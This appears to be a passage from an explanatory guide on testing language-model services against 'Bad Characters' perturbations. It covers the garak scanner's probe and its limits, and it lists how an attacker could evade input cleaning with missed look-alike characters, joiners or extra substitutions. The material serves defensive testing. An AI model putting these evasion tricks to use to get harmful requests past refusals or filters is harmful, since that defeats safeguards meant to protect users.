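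The developer then has to test the whole service, because one program that reads the original text can undo the protection. The simplest way is to send the test string through the service and record exactly what the filter, the model, the log and the reviewer receive.

garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, includes an automated test based on *Bad Characters*. It alters harmful requests with invisible characters, look-alikes, reordering and deletions, and checks whether the model still refuses them. By default it makes one change per request, whereas the 2021 experiments allowed up to five, so a developer should raise the limit before trusting a good result. The test is also in English and covers only refusals. A translation service or spam filter needs its own version, which compares the answers to plain and altered copies of the same text.

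Testers should run the search for harmful changes against the service with its cleaning switched on. Boucher's team did not do this for the OCR defence. An attacker who knew about the cleaning would look for a look-alike character missing from the table, a joiner in a permitted place or a fourth substitution in a line.
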